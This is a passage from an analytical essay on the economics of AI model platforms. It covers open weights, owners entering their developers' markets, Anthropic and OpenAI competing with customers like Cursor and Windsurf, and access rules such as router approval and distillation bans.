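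Qwen's low prices and lasting popularity somewhat resemble Dominate, but Xu and colleagues caution that a good model with good marketing would produce the same patterns. Their theory also assumes that the competing models are about equally capable. According to 凤凰网, the leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, and some cost about a tenth as much to use. A developer who needs the most capable model may pay for a closed one, whatever its experience with Qwen.

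Meta, by contrast, published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025. Meta may have concluded that it was paying to develop a model that mostly helped others, which would fit the part of the theory about rivals reusing an incumbent's work. But in the theory, owners become fully open in the final period and can't take back what they have already released. Meta started again with a closed model family while the old Llama weights stayed in circulation.

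In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models under a permissive licence, but kept its best models behind its API. The theory can't explain this choice because it assumes an owner has only one model and one level of openness. A plausible reason for releasing gpt-oss is that some developers, such as hospitals with sensitive records, need a copy on their own machines and would otherwise use Qwen. OpenAI gives up few sales by serving them with a weaker model, and they may later buy access to a stronger one.

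Chip makers have a simpler reason to publish weights. Models and chips are complements, so cheaper models should increase demand for hardware. Nvidia and AMD each added more than 200 model repositories to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and designed many of the models to run well on their own chips.

### The dispute over releasing weights

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI soon joined. Two days later the letter had 50 signatories, including Google but not Amazon or Anthropic, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家*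 (2026).

Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarizes the signatories' case for open weights. Open weights let organisations choose a model to suit the task and budget, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also strengthen competition among model developers and in chips, cloud computing and applications. The signatories argued that a few closed models could become single points of failure, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* makes a similar case for users, citing the ability to audit a model, modify it and control how it runs.

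Mozilla's examples are closer to generativity in Zittrain's sense. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone. A firm that sells access to a general model would have little reason to build either, and the cassava tool needs a copy of the model on the phone so that it can work without a signal.

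A company that controls its copy of a model may still find it hard to move to another. If it has tuned Qwen for two years, it can keep that model forever, but may find that its experience is much less useful with any other. The letter's argument is about dependence on suppliers, whereas the lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe can remain after the supplier has lost its power.

People who oppose releasing the weights of very capable models are usually worried about misuse. An owner that offers a model only through an API can notice someone preparing a cyberattack, refuse the requests and close the account. It can also fix a flaw in its safeguards for all users the day it finds it. Once the weights are public, anyone with some skill can train the safeguards away, and the owner can't see how people use the model or recall it. Opponents argue that a mistaken release is permanent, while an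 owner who waits too long can still release the weights later. Many of them don't object to releasing the weights of weaker models, because the danger depends on what a model can do.

The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and agreed that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses first.

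That answer is better for some kinds of harm than for others. A company can use an open model to find flaws in its own software, and a repair protects every customer who installs it. However, some systems go unrepaired for years, and an attacker needs only one of them. Defenders would gain less from having the same model against a biological weapon, because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than planning an attack. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for biology than for software.

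Both sides can also cite the gap of two to five months between closed and open models. If an equally capable open model will appear within months, one owner's decision to withhold its weights prevents little in the long run. But those months may be long enough for software makers to repair the flaws that the closed model has found. The delay exists only if the owners of the strongest models keep their weights private at first, and the signatories' own argument about defenders is strongest if somebody does.

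Xu and colleagues leave these harms out of their measure of welfare and say that a full assessment of an openness requirement would include its effects on safety. They also distinguish publishing information from giving it to a regulator in confidence. With confidential disclosure, a regulator can check a model's safety without making the model easier for rivals to use, although the information could leak and the company would still bear the cost of supplying it.

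## When the owner competes with its developers

A developer that pays for access to an AI model may find itself competing with a similar product from the model's owner. Researchers call this owner entry, and app developers call it "Sherlocking". It is much older than AI models. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) traces the word to Apple, which built the functions of an outside search program called Watson into its own program, Sherlock. The owner in Parker and Van Alstyne's model gives developers dates for such moves, but Apple does not, so its developers have to guess.

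### Why owners enter

An owner that takes a share of its developers' sales already profits from their successes, so it needs another reason to compete with them. *Friends or foes?* (Zhu, 2019), a survey of the evidence, gives the textbook reason, which is to fill gaps on a new platform, as console makers do when they write the first games themselves. In 2008 the console makers' own games made up 4.1 percent of titles on the major American consoles, and Cennamo and colleagues found that the share was higher on newly launched machines. But console makers kept releasing games long after their machines had sold well, so they must have had other reasons too.

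One reason an owner competes with its developers is to raise quality. If it finds their work disappointing, it can make a better product itself or use the competition to push them to improve. Leyden cites research by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues, which found that Apple tends to enter categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant sellers.

Another reason for an owner to compete is to capture profit. The owner can see which products sell and copy them, which saves it the cost of finding out what people want. It then free rides on its developers, the reverse of what happens when studios imitate a console maker's hits.

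An owner may also want to block a rival. Netscape's web browser ran on Microsoft's Windows, and Microsoft feared that programs might come to depend on the browser instead of on Windows. Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, effectively eliminated Netscape. Zhu also describes Meerkat, an app that let Twitter users broadcast live video to their followers. Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to the record of who followed whom. Meerkat soon disappeared. Only a platform's owner can both enter a market and withdraw something its competitor there needs.

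### Intel's restraint and Amazon's choices

The best-known study of an owner's motives is Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson's 2007 case study of the processor maker Intel. According to Zhu and Liu's *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Intel competed with outside firms only when their products contained new platform interfaces, the connections through which other products work with the processor. Even then, it used internal structures and processes to signal that it wanted outside firms to make money. In earlier fieldwork, Gawer and Michael Cusumano found that Intel sometimes entered a market because it was unhappy with other firms' products. Both studies examined how managers at one company thought, so they explain Intel's motives better than they measure the effect on outside firms.

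Zhu and Liu looked for the same restraint at Amazon, which sells goods itself and lets outside merchants sell on its site. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only outside merchants offered. By April 2014, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent.

Amazon mostly chose products that were already successful. The better a product sold and the higher its price, the more likely Amazon was to start selling it too. The odds were 25 percent higher for products rated above 4 out of 5 than for those with no ratings. Amazon was less likely to enter when merchants had to put more work into selling a product, which Zhu and Liu measured by the number of customer questions merchants answered. Each additional answer per month was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of entry.

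Zhu and Liu use this result to explain the contrast with Intel. A firm that designs a device for Intel's processors spends heavily on something that may be useless elsewhere, and would hesitate if Intel often took over good products. A merchant can list a kettle on Amazon for almost nothing and come out ahead even if Amazon takes over the sale a few months later. Amazon therefore loses less by competing than Intel would. Zhu and Liu acknowledge that Amazon may instead have avoided those products because it didn't want to answer the questions itself.

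Buyers seem to have gained when Amazon began selling products that its merchants already offered. Zhu and Liu matched each of these products with a similar one that Amazon had not started selling. The products Amazon chose had about the same prices, cost $1.84 less to ship, and had higher sales. But merchants were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product after Amazon began selling it, and affected merchants cut the number of products they listed by 24.1 percent compared with others.

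*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) reached a milder conclusion using every sale of home and kitchen goods on Amazon's German site from July 2016 to May 2021. When Amazon began selling a product that an outside merchant had introduced, the paper found no effect on the outside merchants' total revenue over the next 40 weeks. Amazon's own sales were typically 3 to 7 percent of what the merchants had been selling, and Amazon dropped 40 percent of the products within those 40 weeks.

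Merchants introduced fewer new products after Amazon entered, but the decline was larger after a large outside merchant entered. Crawford and colleagues attribute both declines to regression to the mean. A merchant attracts competitors after an unusually successful product, and its next product will probably be less successful regardless of who entered. This could also explain part of the 24.1 percent, though Zhu and Liu's matching should have removed some of the effect.

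Amazon supplied the German data, paid Crawford and colleagues for their time, and had the right to approve the paper's release, but it had no role in the design or analysis. Outsiders could hardly have got such complete records any other way. The estimates exclude cases in which Amazon entered early in a product's life, because rising demand might have caused both Amazon's entry and later sales. A merchant with a new hit has the most to lose in those cases.

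### When developers only expect entry

The possibility that an owner will compete can change what developers build, even before the owner has built anything itself. In the earlier example, an improved chess program would cost its author $6,000 in time and bring in $10,000. Suppose there is an even chance that the computer's maker will soon add a free chess program, which would leave the author with a tenth of the sales. The expected income is then half of $10,000 plus half of $1,000, or $5,500. That is less than the cost, so the author drops the project. An author with ten times the audience would expect $55,000 and carry on.

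Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple launched an app or feature that competed with iPhone developers. Google entered the same area 84 percent of the time, and in four out of five of those cases Apple had gone first. Android developers could therefore guess Google's next move from Apple's. Wen and Zhu studied three areas that Apple had entered and Google had not: flashlights, podcasts, and Guided Access, which locks a phone to a single app. They compared the threatened Android apps with those of unaffected developers in the same category.

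Developers threatened by Google's entry reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1 percent and raised their prices by 1.8 percent. They seem to have decided to earn what they could from those apps before Google entered. When entry looked imminent, they also shifted effort to other apps, updating their existing ones 4 percent more and releasing between 3 and 10 percent more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8 percent. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers wanted to be strong competitors if Google stayed out and attractive acquisitions if it entered.

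How much users lose depends on what developers would otherwise have made. The stores already had many flashlight apps, and a developer who tries something new instead of making another may add variety. But the developer may have avoided the new area before because it was less profitable. The evidence comes from only three kinds of app. A developer who sold the same app in both stores would also have lost iPhone customers to Apple directly, so part of the 5.1 percent could reflect that loss instead of fear of Google.

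Leyden's figures suggest that the owner's entry into a market also deters developers who have not yet entered it. The study covers 22 times Apple entered a market in its own store between 2016 and 2021, using similar apps in Google's store for comparison. The number of new competitors in those markets fell by about 22 percent after Apple arrived, but existing developers were no more likely to leave. That makes sense if most of an app's cost comes before its release, because existing developers have already spent that money and may as well stay, while potential entrants can still choose another idea.

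### After the owner arrives

Existing developers sometimes work harder when the platform owner competes with them. On May 28, 2015, Google released Photos, a free app for organising and editing pictures, without announcing it beforehand. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 1,266 photography apps and 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. They separated major updates from bug fixes by searching each update's release notes for words such as "feature" and "new".

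After Google's entry, the chance that a photography app had a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to entertainment apps. The abstract of the 2018 journal version, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, gives this as "9.6%", which makes the rise sound small. In the working paper, only 1.8 percent of all monthly observations included a major update, so the chance must have risen several-fold. However, according to a footnote there, developers release a major update about every two months, which is hard to reconcile with 1.8 percent. The finding that major updates became more likely is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much.

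Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have raced to keep up with a strong rival, or Google's launch might have drawn attention to photography apps in general, bringing other developers more users and suggestions. They found little sign of racing, because the apps' ratings had not fallen and falling ratings did not predict updates. The number of reviews did rise, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

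That supports the attention explanation only in part. An update can bring in reviews, so some of the reviews may be a result of the updates rather than a cause. A developer might also start racing on the day Google's app appears, long before any rating falls. Three months is too short to tell whether the extra updates were a lasting improvement or a last effort before giving up. The journal version adds that the effect was strongest for larger developers and those with apps in several categories.

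Leyden also found that activity around existing apps, measured by how quickly new ratings arrived, increased after Apple's entries. But the gains went to apps that were fairly different from Apple's, while the most similar apps gained nothing and may have lost activity. Existing apps also became more likely to charge, even though Apple's versions were free. A free Apple app probably draws away people who would never have paid, on whom ad-funded apps depend, and leaves those who want something more specialised.

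The effect on pricing also depended on the form of Apple's entry. Ten of the 22 entries were separate apps, such as the measuring tool Measure, and twelve were features built into the iPhone's operating system, which reach every user automatically. The built-in features raised other developers' prices about 12 times as much as the separate apps did. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points after a built-in feature and hardly changed after a separate app.

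Jamison (2026), in *What Makes an App Succeed?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, reports that when Apple launched an app, similar apps from outside developers tended to gain downloads, but when Google did so, they tended to lose them. Jamison writes that the research analysed over 400,000 apps, but the paper behind the article, by Jamison and Yu, uses 45,289 because they dropped apps with missing information or descriptions in other languages.

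Jamison and Yu suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies make money. Apple earns money from phones, so it benefits when a whole category of apps improves, and it places its own apps close to existing ones. Google earns money from advertising and tends to launch more distinctive apps, which may draw users away from other developers' apps. This explanation is plausible, but Apple may have entered categories that were already growing. The result for Google doesn't contradict the Photos study, since developers can release more updates while losing downloads.

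Cennamo and colleagues concluded that a console owner's hits drew independent studios into a genre but that very frequent releases drove them out. In their estimates, however, frequent releases went with a much weaker attraction, not repulsion. The effect of the owner's hits was about 0.041 on most consoles and 0.008 on those whose owners released games very often. The finding that studios used smaller teams is also less secure, because it holds when the researchers count the owner's hits over the past 12 months but not over 6 or 18.

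### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how closely the owner's product replaces the developer's. When Amazon sells the same kettle as a merchant, often with cheaper delivery, the merchant has little left to offer and gains little from Amazon's interest in the product. Apps are rarely identical. Leyden scored how closely each app's description matched Apple's, where 1 means identical, and found a median of about 0.64 and no app as high as 0.90. A photo editor with unusual filters can therefore benefit when millions of people start caring about photo editing.

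Whether developers expect an entry also matters. Foerderer and colleagues chose the Photos case partly because Google had rarely entered its developers' markets before, while Apple had done so several times. Android developers probably hadn't planned for it. On a platform whose owner enters often, some developers will have stayed away years earlier, and comparing apps before and after an entry can't count them.

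The studies also measure different outcomes, and a single entry by a platform owner can lead to more updates, more downloads, higher prices and fewer newcomers. Foerderer and colleagues found more newcomers in Google's rankings of new photography apps, which seems to conflict with the 22 percent decline Leyden found. But those rankings also included recently updated apps, so a burst of updates could have produced much the same change.

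How developers respond also depends on whether they sell elsewhere. Leyden describes a study by Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi of what happened after Apple launched its Files app in 2017. Developers who sold only in Apple's store worked harder on their file-management apps, while those who also sold in Google's store moved their effort there.

The same owner has different effects in different markets when it competes with its developers. In Leyden's 22 cases, many markets showed no effect, and the effects in the others often went in opposite directions. A ban on such competition would therefore prevent some benefit as well as some harm. Leyden favours supervision tailored to each case, which is reasonable on this evidence but would require regulators to judge each market as it changes.

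### A supplier that sells the model and the product

The same conflict arises when the maker of an AI model sells finished products built on it. The coding tool Cursor, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, which competes for many of the same programmers. Cursor pays Anthropic for each request it sends to Claude, while Claude Code's requests cost Anthropic only what it takes to run the model.

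Suppose a coding job costs an AI supplier $2 in computing. The supplier charges developers $5 for it, earning $3, and a developer sells the finished job for $8. If the supplier sells the job itself for $8 and spends $1 on support, it earns $5. It could cut its price to $6 and still earn $3, but a developer who matched that price would have only $1 left to cover its own costs. Economists call this a margin squeeze.

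The supplier also has a reason not to do it, because at $6 it earns no more from the customer than it did when the developer made the sale. Crawford and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economist Federico Etro about Amazon, which collects a commission on merchants' sales and so gains from selling a product itself only when it can do the job better or when merchants have too much market power. But the supplier's reason to hold back weakens if the developer sends half its jobs to another company's model, because the supplier then earns only $1.50 a job on average and gains more by winning the customer directly. Multihoming therefore gives the supplier more reason to compete, even though it protects the developer from the supplier's terms.

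### Windsurf loses direct access to Claude

Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, also depended on Claude. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family of models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf turned to other companies that host Claude but warned its users of temporary shortages. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

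Anthropic said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships. A few days later, co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it would be working with in the future.

Both reasons may have been true, since a company short of capacity has to turn somebody away and would naturally start with a customer about to join its main competitor. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude after the sale to OpenAI fell through in July and another AI company, Cognition, bought it instead. This suggests that OpenAI's involvement mattered, though Anthropic may also have had more computing power by then.

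Windsurf's case is closer to Meerkat's than to the photography apps' because Windsurf was harmed by losing access rather than by a better rival. The public dispute was about OpenAI and capacity, though Claude Code also stood to gain. Losing access did less damage to Windsurf than to Meerkat because other companies hosted the same model. A developer with only one possible supplier would not have had that option.

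### What has happened and what developers fear

By August 2026, more of the model makers' customers were in Cursor's position. According to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by the technology publication The Information, the design company Canva now competes with an Anthropic product in its core business. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own applications. These reports are based on conversations with researchers and developers, and many of the worries are about things that have not happened.

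| What the supplier controls | What has happened | What developers fear |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a model, and when | Anthropic curtailed Windsurf's access. The US government has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, to customers approved one by one. | The supplier keeps its best models for its own products permanently. |
| What the model will do for customers | Anthropic weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks. The two companies need not apply such limits when the model runs their own products. | Competing products stay worse for reasons that outsiders cannot check. |
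| Information about customers' use | The supplier processes the requests and bills for them, so it knows which customers are growing. | The supplier uses this knowledge to choose which products to copy. |

A console maker can't do most of this. It can release its own games, but they have to run on the same console as everyone else's. The quality of an AI product depends heavily on the model inside it, so a developer whose rival has a better model may lose however well it designs the rest of its product.

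It is hard to tell caution from favouritism. A company that is still testing a model has something its customers can't buy, and a limit on hacking advice protects the public whether or not it also hurts a competitor. 龙 reports only that the companies are free to run their own products without the limits, not that they do. Stronger evidence of favouritism would be a supplier's own product repeatedly getting each new model months before paying developers, or doing an ordinary task, such as designing a poster, that the same model refuses to do for Canva.

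The fear that AI suppliers will use customers' usage data to compete with them resembles an older dispute. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using merchants' private sales data to guide its own retail business. Crawford and colleagues found that when Amazon began selling products that merchants already sold in Germany, its entry looked more like an attempt to make its site attractive than to take their sales. No comparable study exists for AI suppliers. Their contracts with businesses commonly rule out training on customers' data by default, but a supplier could still learn from its bills alone that legal products are growing quickly.

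Suppliers also have reasons to keep selling. 龙 calls API sales a core source of revenue for both companies, worth billions of dollars, and cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's total revenue reached about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. Withholding models from competitors would also invite an antitrust investigation. But finished products may earn more than API sales, and API access makes it easier for other firms to distil a model, which means training a new one on its answers. Anthropic has warned that a distilled copy could have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation entirely is basically impossible, so a supplier worried enough about this might stop selling access to its strongest model.

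### Developers that train their own models

To depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, Cursor and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, have begun training their own models. The Information expects others to follow. With the same invented figures, a developer that pays $5 a job for a supplier's model and could run its own for $2 would recover a $30 million training cost after ten million jobs. Its model only needs to handle routine work, such as completing a line of code, because the developer can keep buying the supplier's stronger model for the rest.

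A developer can also fine-tune open weights on its own records, such as which suggestions programmers accepted or how lawyers corrected a draft. A supplier would find such records hard to collect without selling a similar product, which may be one reason suppliers enter developers' markets.

In *The Complementor's Dilemma*, Liu, Hummel and colleagues describe how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, became independent of the networks that helped it grow. Douyin went from 0.75 million users to 208 million between 2016 and 2018. More than 56 percent of them first downloaded it because friends shared its videos on established networks such as WeChat and Weibo. Douyin at first avoided adding social features that would have made it look like a competitor. By the time WeChat and Weibo blocked its videos, it had enough users to keep growing. Liu and colleagues advise developers to build independence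 before confronting the platform they rely on, but say that few manage it.

Cursor and Harvey have a harder task than Douyin in one respect. Douyin needed the networks to find users, but it could keep those users once it had them. A coding tool always needs a good model, and the best models keep improving, so a developer that stops training soon falls behind. Cursor also has to compete with Claude Code while still buying models from Anthropic.

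Their response matches Wen and Zhu's finding that developers with popular products invest more when the owner threatens to enter. Two large companies are too few to show how most AI developers respond, and smaller developers can't spend $30 million on a model. Smaller developers are more likely to do what the other threatened Android developers did and move to work that the supplier seems unlikely to want. Zhu and Liu similarly advised Amazon's merchants to sell many modest products instead of one hit, or to choose products that take effort to sell. A developer building on an AI model might offer a tool that checks contracts under the rules of one small industry, where the supplier would have to learn the trade to win a few hundred customers.

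## Rules on who may build on an AI model

Developers who serve a small industry to avoid competing with their supplier still need its permission to use the model. Owners of AI models restrict who may build on them and for what purpose. They say they do so to prevent misuse, stop others from copying a model by training on its answers, ration scarce computing power, and comply with legal or government demands. They rarely cite commercial interest, though most of their rules also serve it.

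| Rule | Reason the owner gives | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI must approve services that pass on direct access to its models | Consistent safeguards against misuse | Squeezes out cut-price resellers and gives OpenAI a say over services that also sell rivals' models |
| Customers may not train substitutes on OpenAI's outputs | A copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards | Slows down cheaper rivals |
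| Anthropic refuses companies that owners in China or another unsupported region control | Security, copying and foreign competition | Anthropic states this one openly |
| Organisations must apply to use Anthropic's Mythos | Misuse in hacking and biology | Anthropic decides which security firms get the stronger tool |
| OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 only to customers the US government had cleared | A request from the government | Cost OpenAI early sales |
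| Claude's flat-rate plans stopped covering outside agent tools | Scarce computing power | Steers programmers towards Claude Code |

### Misuse

According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's new rules, the company protects against misuse in two ways. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it runs separate systems for monitoring traffic and investigating abuse. The training applies wherever the model runs, but the other systems work only where OpenAI or a careful partner operates them. OpenAI therefore has a reason to care which intermediaries offer its model to users.

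Some rules restrict what developers can make. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and automating high-stakes legal decisions without human review. The lawyer who signs off a contract checker's work therefore helps it comply with the policy, as well as being an asset that rivals find hard to copy. A hobbyist who wanted to build a tool that gives tenants tailored legal advice would also need to find a lawyer. The rule protects tenants from bad advice but also favours firms that already employ lawyers.

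OpenAI screened developers strictly at first and then loosened its rules, whereas Cennamo and Santaló recommend starting permissively and becoming stricter. In 2021 it set requirements case by case and ruled out programs that wrote tweets or Instagram posts. By 2022 developers had to wait for approval through an "App Review". That October it let them go ahead once they had submitted an app, and in November it stopped requiring them to register and began monitoring how they used the model instead. One likely reason is that the owner of a hosted model, unlike a console maker, can see every request, so it can watch what developers do instead of judging their plans. OpenAI brought back prior approval in October 2026 for services that pass the model on to others.

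Model owners keep their tightest controls for hacking and biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra, released in 2026, as its first model able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI asks developers who use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to list in advance the internet addresses their requests will come from. It may also temporarily revoke access to models under its cybersecurity safeguards when a customer's suspicious traffic passes set thresholds.

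Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Two firms selling security tools may build on the same underlying model and get different help from it, depending on which form they use. An application process also suits an established company better than a talented student, though Zittrain expected unplanned inventions to come from students and hobbyists, among others.

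The misuse explanation is fairly convincing here because the limits apply where misuse would be dangerous. Anthropic competes with its customers mainly in programming and office work, so a restriction meant to hurt them would more likely have targeted those areas.

### OpenAI's approval rule

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a rule that took effect on November 20. Anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly, must first obtain OpenAI's review and approval. Using a model to power an application's own features does not by itself require approval. For example, a contract-checking application can keep calling OpenAI's API as before, but a company that sells other firms access to the API must apply.

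EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI named model routers and AI gateways as examples. A model router gives a developer one account and one interface for many companies' models, and sends each request to the model that the developer or the router's software picks. A gateway does much the same, with more emphasis on tracking costs and keeping a service running. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, offers a gateway that lets a developer change models by editing one line of text, without opening an account with each model's maker. If one supplier fails, the gateway can send the request to another.

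An approved service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. Suppose a router serves 10,000 customers through one OpenAI account, and one of them tries to write malware. OpenAI sees a single caller, so it can only cut off all 10,000 or none. If the router attaches an identifier to each customer's requests, OpenAI can block only that customer without learning their name.

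According to 虎嗅网's reading of the announcement, OpenAI also wants customers banned by one service to stay banned at others. Anonymous identifiers alone can't achieve this, because the same person would have a different one at each router. The services would have to share information linking a customer's identifiers, which would be hard for routers that promise anonymity. One such router is b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It had two million users by July and lets them log in and pay with cryptocurrency.

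#### What resellers were selling

Unofficial resellers give OpenAI reason to worry about quality. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit described by 虎嗅网, compared official APIs with those of resellers who claimed to offer the same models. The resellers' performance was up to 47.21 percent lower, and 45.83 percent of the tests designed to recognise a model by its answers failed to confirm the reseller's claim. Because a reseller uses the model's name, while a product such as a contract checker has its own, a buyer who gets poor answers from a reseller's "GPT" may well blame OpenAI.

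In another study that 虎嗅网 cites, researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free reseller services. Nine injected malicious code into the answers, 17 went after cloud-computing credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

Others undercut OpenAI by pooling stolen accounts, free credits and shared subscriptions and selling access at 5 to 30 percent of the official price. These sellers were presumably already breaking OpenAI's terms, and they are the least likely to apply for approval. The new rule will help against them mainly if customers can check who has approval. The rule's direct burden falls on routers that operate openly.

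#### What the rule means for multihoming

Routers make multihoming, or building on several models, easier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard*, Google, Anthropic and Meta each handle their APIs differently, so a developer who changes models must rewrite code. OpenAI has proposed a shared format, Open Responses, which Vercel, Hugging Face and others support. If rivals adopt it, developers could switch more easily, but the rivals would have to adapt while OpenAI's existing customers would not need to change anything.

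OpenRouter, the best-known router, offers more than 300 models at their makers' prices and charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers add credit. A developer who spends $10,000 a month pays $550 in fees, probably less than it would cost to have an engineer maintain several connections. Being able to switch providers in an afternoon also gives a developer more bargaining power over price.

The owner of a leading model therefore has mixed feelings about routers. It may fear, as Microsoft did with Netscape, that developers will depend on the router and treat the models behind it as interchangeable. The approval rule gives OpenAI power over a business that makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to switch to other models.

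Two things limit that power. A developer can still open accounts directly with several suppliers and run its own routing software. This seems to fall outside the rule because it gives nobody else access. OpenAI would also lose business if it refused a router, because the router's customers could switch to Claude or a Chinese model on the same service with almost no effort. 虎嗅网 argues that OpenAI prefers licensing to a ban for that reason. Routers reach customers who can't buy directly because of high prices, payment problems or regional limits, and licensed routers take over some of the work of policing those customers.

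Requiring approval could also protect large routers from smaller competitors. The payments company Stripe, which announced in August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion, can afford staff to investigate abuse. A new router with three employees might not be able to afford them, even if its customers are honest. OpenAI has promised consistent and proportionate decisions based on documented behaviour, but 虎嗅网 found no detail on how it will make them. If OpenAI refused careful routers that send much of their traffic to its rivals but approved similar ones that don't, that would be good evidence of a commercial motive.

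The rule's boundary is also unclear. A coding tool that lets its users choose between GPT and Claude from a menu uses the models within its own features. A chat program that only passes messages to the model the user chooses is much closer to direct access. Many products fall between these two, and their developers can't be certain how OpenAI will classify them.

### Training on a model's answers

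OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to prepare training material for models meant as alternatives to its own. The ban covers copying answers, and also using an OpenAI model to write training tasks, score another model's attempts or filter that model's training data, even if someone else does the training. Research, evaluation and ordinary product development remain allowed, and a customer's contract can permit exceptions. Anthropic likewise prohibits training other models on its outputs without prior authorisation, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a summary of the terms in force since November 12, 2026.

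OpenAI's stated reason is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". That is true of a copy with dangerous abilities. But the rule applies to models that compete with OpenAI's whether or not they are dangerous, so it is not based only on safety. It would seem to cover a small model that only sorts legal email, if the developer had trained it on GPT's answers to stop paying for GPT.

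The ban makes it harder for developers to become independent of their model supplier. Suppose the makers of a contract checker have two years of GPT's draft comments, each with a lawyer's correction, and want to tune Qwen on them. Using the drafts to build a replacement for GPT would probably break the rule, because they are OpenAI's outputs. Using the lawyers' own notes on the original contracts would probably be safe. Cursor has the same problem with its record of accepted suggestions when a supplier's model wrote them.

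The ban also strengthens the lock-in on which Xu and colleagues' openness trap depends, because it stops developers from carrying some of their experience to another model. A developer who might want to switch later should record which of its data came from each model and which came from people.

The training ban is hard to enforce because GPT's text looks much like other text. Unusual volumes of requests are easier to notice, but a router can hide them by mixing one customer's traffic with everyone else's. The approval rule and the training ban therefore support each other. An approved router has to investigate suspicious customers, which helps detect copying.

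### Regions and governments

Anthropic has long refused to serve some countries, including China. Its updated policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, also restricts companies according to who owns them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars any entity that is headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. A software company in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. It could use Claude if the Chinese company owned only 40 percent and had no control.

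Anthropic called the update a clarification. It had already set a 50 percent threshold in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. There it argued, among other reasons, that companies controlled from those regions could use its models to advance their own through distillation, and could then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic presents this as a matter of democratic interests as well as security. Platform owners rarely name competition as a reason for refusing customers, though Anthropic is describing competition between countries, not competition for its own sales.

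The rule hurts Anthropic because the developers it turns away will build on other models. Qwen and DeepSeek's models are the obvious choices, and each new developer adds to the tools and experience around them. Some developers will instead look for ways around the rule. 虎嗅网 names regional limits, along with high prices and payment difficulties, as a cause of the reseller trade. Restrictions like Anthropic's therefore contribute to the problem that another owner's approval rule is meant to solve.

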